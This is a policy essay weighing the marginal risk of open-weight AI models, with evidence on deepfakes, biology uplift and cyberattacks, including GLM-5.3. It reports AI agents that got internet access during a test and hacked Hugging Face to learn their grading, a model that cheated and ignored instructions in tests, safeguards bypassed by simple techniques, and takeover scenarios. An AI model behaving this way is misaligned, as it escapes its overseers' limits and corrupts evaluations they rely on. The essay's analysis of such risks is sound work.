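"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" accepts that low marginal risk may not last, and anyone can repeat its test on a newer model. Closed models also provide some warning, because they have usually reached a given level of ability first. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Testers can use that time to learn what the next open models are likely to do. The warning disappears when an open model matches the leading closed models, as one from China did in July 2026.

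Two of the Stanford authors, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), have since conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still expect dangerous behavior to become visible well before it causes serious harm. If they are right, repeated testing is a reasonable policy, at least when the behavior appears in a model that its developer can still withdraw.

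### AI takeover and unknown risks

The Stanford framework leaves out scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans, and its analysis has to start from a named threat. Some safety researchers doubt that marginal risk could cover such scenarios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, which it distinguishes from dangers that AI creates, such as rogue systems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline.

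Marginal risk can still be defined without the missing baseline. If the risk without AI is zero, the marginal risk is the whole risk. That risk is hard to estimate, though, because there are no past takeovers to count. The number of models also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double it, and that escaped systems might exchange code or strategies.

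*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a forum post, argues that open release could make loss of control worse because users can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is again a dispute over the burden of proof, and both sides have even less data here.

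A more substantial reply comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They argue that it needs some means of doing great harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that society can defend against each of these. Their main example comes from OpenAI, a closed developer. In 2026 hundreds of its agents got access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this.

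But those methods depend on whoever runs the model, and with open weights that can be anyone. Defending against specific dangers also does little about dangers nobody has thought of. The critics have found a gap in the framework's coverage of takeover, though they have not shown that open release is the main source of the danger.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made a broader case against restricting access. They contrasted nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm regardless of who has the models. They argued that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few providers, so a single failure can do widespread damage.

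The other camp's figures support the point about enforcement. Seger and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. With training costs falling this fast, a restriction may not hold back a capability for long.

The emphasis on resilience extends the authors' earlier preference for stopping attacks downstream of the model. Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged the US government to fund risk assessment and recommended strengthening the targets of attacks. By November 2026, resilience had become the center of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL and wrote that resilience, the most neglected defense, "must become central".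 They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They grant that slowing things down can provide valuable time.

Another reason to hesitate over restrictions is that they could concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the most capable models, those companies and the governments that license them gain influence over everyone else, and that influence may be as hard to undo as a release. Seger and colleagues propose sharing power in other ways, such as special access for researchers and auditors, staged release and democratic oversight. These would improve scrutiny, but with special access and staged release, the developer still decides who gets access.

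Open release may not solve the problem either. Bengio observes that a company whose open model becomes an industry standard can use other people's improvements for free and hire from the community around the model.

Both camps want more resilience and disagree mainly about whether it must come before release. Seger and colleagues would hold back the most dangerous models until society can cope with them, and expect that some will then be safe to publish. Kapoor and his co-authors expect the models to spread anyway, so they would focus on preparing for them. Which course is better for a given danger depends on whether defenders can prepare faster than the capability spreads. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that AI agents will shift the advantage to attackers, and call for urgent action.

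## What the evidence shows on image abuse, biology and cyberattacks

Since the Stanford authors gave their verdicts in 2023 and 2024, researchers have counted harm on a large scale only for abusive images. Nearly all the newer evidence on biology and cyberattacks comes from tests of what models, or people using them, can do.

### Image abuse

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open image models considerable, though they noted that a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020. Their reason was that users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the modified model with people who have little skill. They thought it was no longer feasible to stop open image models from spreading, because many run on a laptop or even a phone. They recommended cracking down on versions tailored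 for abuse and on the distribution of the images.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models tailored to depict real people. Most were on CivitAI, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women. Download counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual, but they fit the 2024 reasoning, since people can make and share such versions only if they have the weights. In May 2025 CivitAI banned models of real people under pressure from a payment processor. The ban was close to what the Stanford paper had called for, but it didn't affect copies already on people's computers.

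The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count doesn't separate open models from closed ones, but the charity warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline. In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. That figure is less informative than it looks because the vast majority of the reports, according to Bloomberg, came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it collected for training AI.

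Closed systems can also cause this harm on a large scale. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the closed chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so it covers more than nonconsensual intimate imagery.

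An open image model adds much less risk if the baseline is a closed system as poorly guarded as Grok was that month. But xAI could restrict the feature, as it did in January 2026 after regulators in several countries intervened, and no open developer can restrict copies already in use. The paper's 2024 conclusion therefore still holds when open models are compared with closed image generators that refuse such requests, though the Grok case shows that not all closed generators do.

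### Biology

The authors objected that studies of biological weapons had not compared language models with the internet. Two studies from early 2024 made that comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams role-play attackers planning an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

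The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan et al., 2024), gave related tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. With only 25 people on each side of a comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

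Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies but thought it mattered more that information might not be the main barrier to such an attack.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tested how dangerous others could make the models, and Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with open models already available, it might add slightly to biological capabilities, but it did not advance them substantially.

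This marginal-risk assessment uses two baselines, and it is better than testing only the model as shipped because it accounts for what users may do after release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it compared gpt-oss with o3 only on ability. Somebody with the gpt-oss weights could avoid the refusals and monitoring that o3 customers had to deal with.

Two trials published in 2026 tested novices and got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had 153 people attempt laboratory procedures like those used to produce a virus. The share who completed the core sequence was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that models made success on a typical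 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on computer tasks instead of laboratory work. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and about nine in ten reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the trials suggest that models help people much more with knowledge than with laboratory work, which partly supports the Stanford authors' doubts that lack of information is the barrier. If closed models' safeguards are that easy to get past, an open model also adds less risk by comparison.

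Neither trial settles the question for current models, because both used models from around mid-2025. A year later, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. So people can now download models that are generally stronger than those the novices used, but the assessment doesn't show how much better a novice would do in a laboratory.

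### Cyberattacks and the open models' lag

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk covered only the automated search for software flaws, and they said that malware needed a separate analysis. Attackers already had automated search tools, and the authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They also doubted that a closed developer could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security team's. Their finding explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically.

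The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also tests models on simulated networks, where they have to carry an attack through many steps. On a 32-step network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

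These networks have no active defenders, so good results on them don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

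On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Only selected security partners got access at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, but critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce after people download a model. Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start. It had limited Mythos Preview to trusted organizations since April, and they had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

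### GLM-5.3 against three baselines

How much risk GLM-5.3 added depends heavily on the comparison.

| Baseline | What the comparison asks | Marginal risk of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models' capability | Can it do anything that no closed model could? | Little or none |
| Closed models with safeguards | Does it help an attacker whom a closed developer would block? | Considerable |
| Earlier open models | Does it help an attacker who already had the best open model? | Considerable at release |

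GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview in capability but behind newer closed models. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article about Anthropic's warning, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits (attacks that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both had 410 attempts, the rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at building exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). On the research group Epoch AI's index of several cyber tests, GLM-5.3 stood where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

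The comparison changes when closed models' safeguards are included. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors.

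Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers consider open models dangerous. It also chose the techniques, and others might have worked on Claude. But the British institute has no such commercial interest, and it found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Closed developers have also partly solved the problem of telling criminals from security teams. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

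GLM-5.3 was a large step up from earlier open models. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop exploits more than double its predecessor's. Its closest open rival was probably Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that British and American government testers had examined in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on the same test. Different organizations ran the tests, so the 22-point gap is only a rough measure.

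The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Cheating can inflate a model's score, which is a reason to compare results from several testers.

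For a government deciding whether to restrict a release, the capability baseline is the least useful of the three, because most criminals could not use Mythos Preview. Without GLM-5.3, they would have had older open models, closed models with safeguards, and conventional hacking tools. Its marginal risk is what it adds to the best of these. By that measure, the evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 considerably increased what attackers could do in late August 2026. The increase is partly temporary, since another open model might have reached the same level some months later. The next open model of similar strength will appear to add almost nothing, because GLM-5.3 is now part of the baseline.

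### Defensive uses and harm so far

Defenders can use the same abilities. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. eWeek reports that it found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have such tools too, not only the organizations that a few closed developers select. The argument is strong for projects that lack access to Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

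But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is a problem for the 2024 verdict, which was based on the assumption that defenders would keep their advantage. Even if defenders have better models, they may still lose time between writing a fix and delivering it.

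None of these tests shows that criminals have done the same. In June 2026, a security researcher told Axios that many AI-made exploits and malicious programs found in real use were not very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said on October 6 that he saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month or more since the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Blanco summarizes Lambert as finding that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model. Lambert even thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have accelerated existing trouble and led to more incidents, but not caused a new kind of disaster.

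Later that month, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October", and news followed of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry now faced. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. He also pointed out that the Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

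The disclosure counts measure flaws that people found, often in order to fix them, so they don't establish that open models caused more harm. Lambert describes the rise in vulnerabilities as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. If attackers exploited a steady share of a growing number of flaws, they would exploit more of them. But the counts don't separate the effects of open models from those of closed ones.

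It is also harder to trace an attack to an open model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organizations. Anthropic knew this because it could examine the group's accounts. Z.ai has no such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 on somebody else's server, and a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Public reports therefore probably miss more of the harm done with open models than with closed ones. Lambert's observation is decent evidence against an immediate catastrophe, which people would have noticed whatever its source, but much weaker evidence that ordinary cybercrime with open models has stayed rare.
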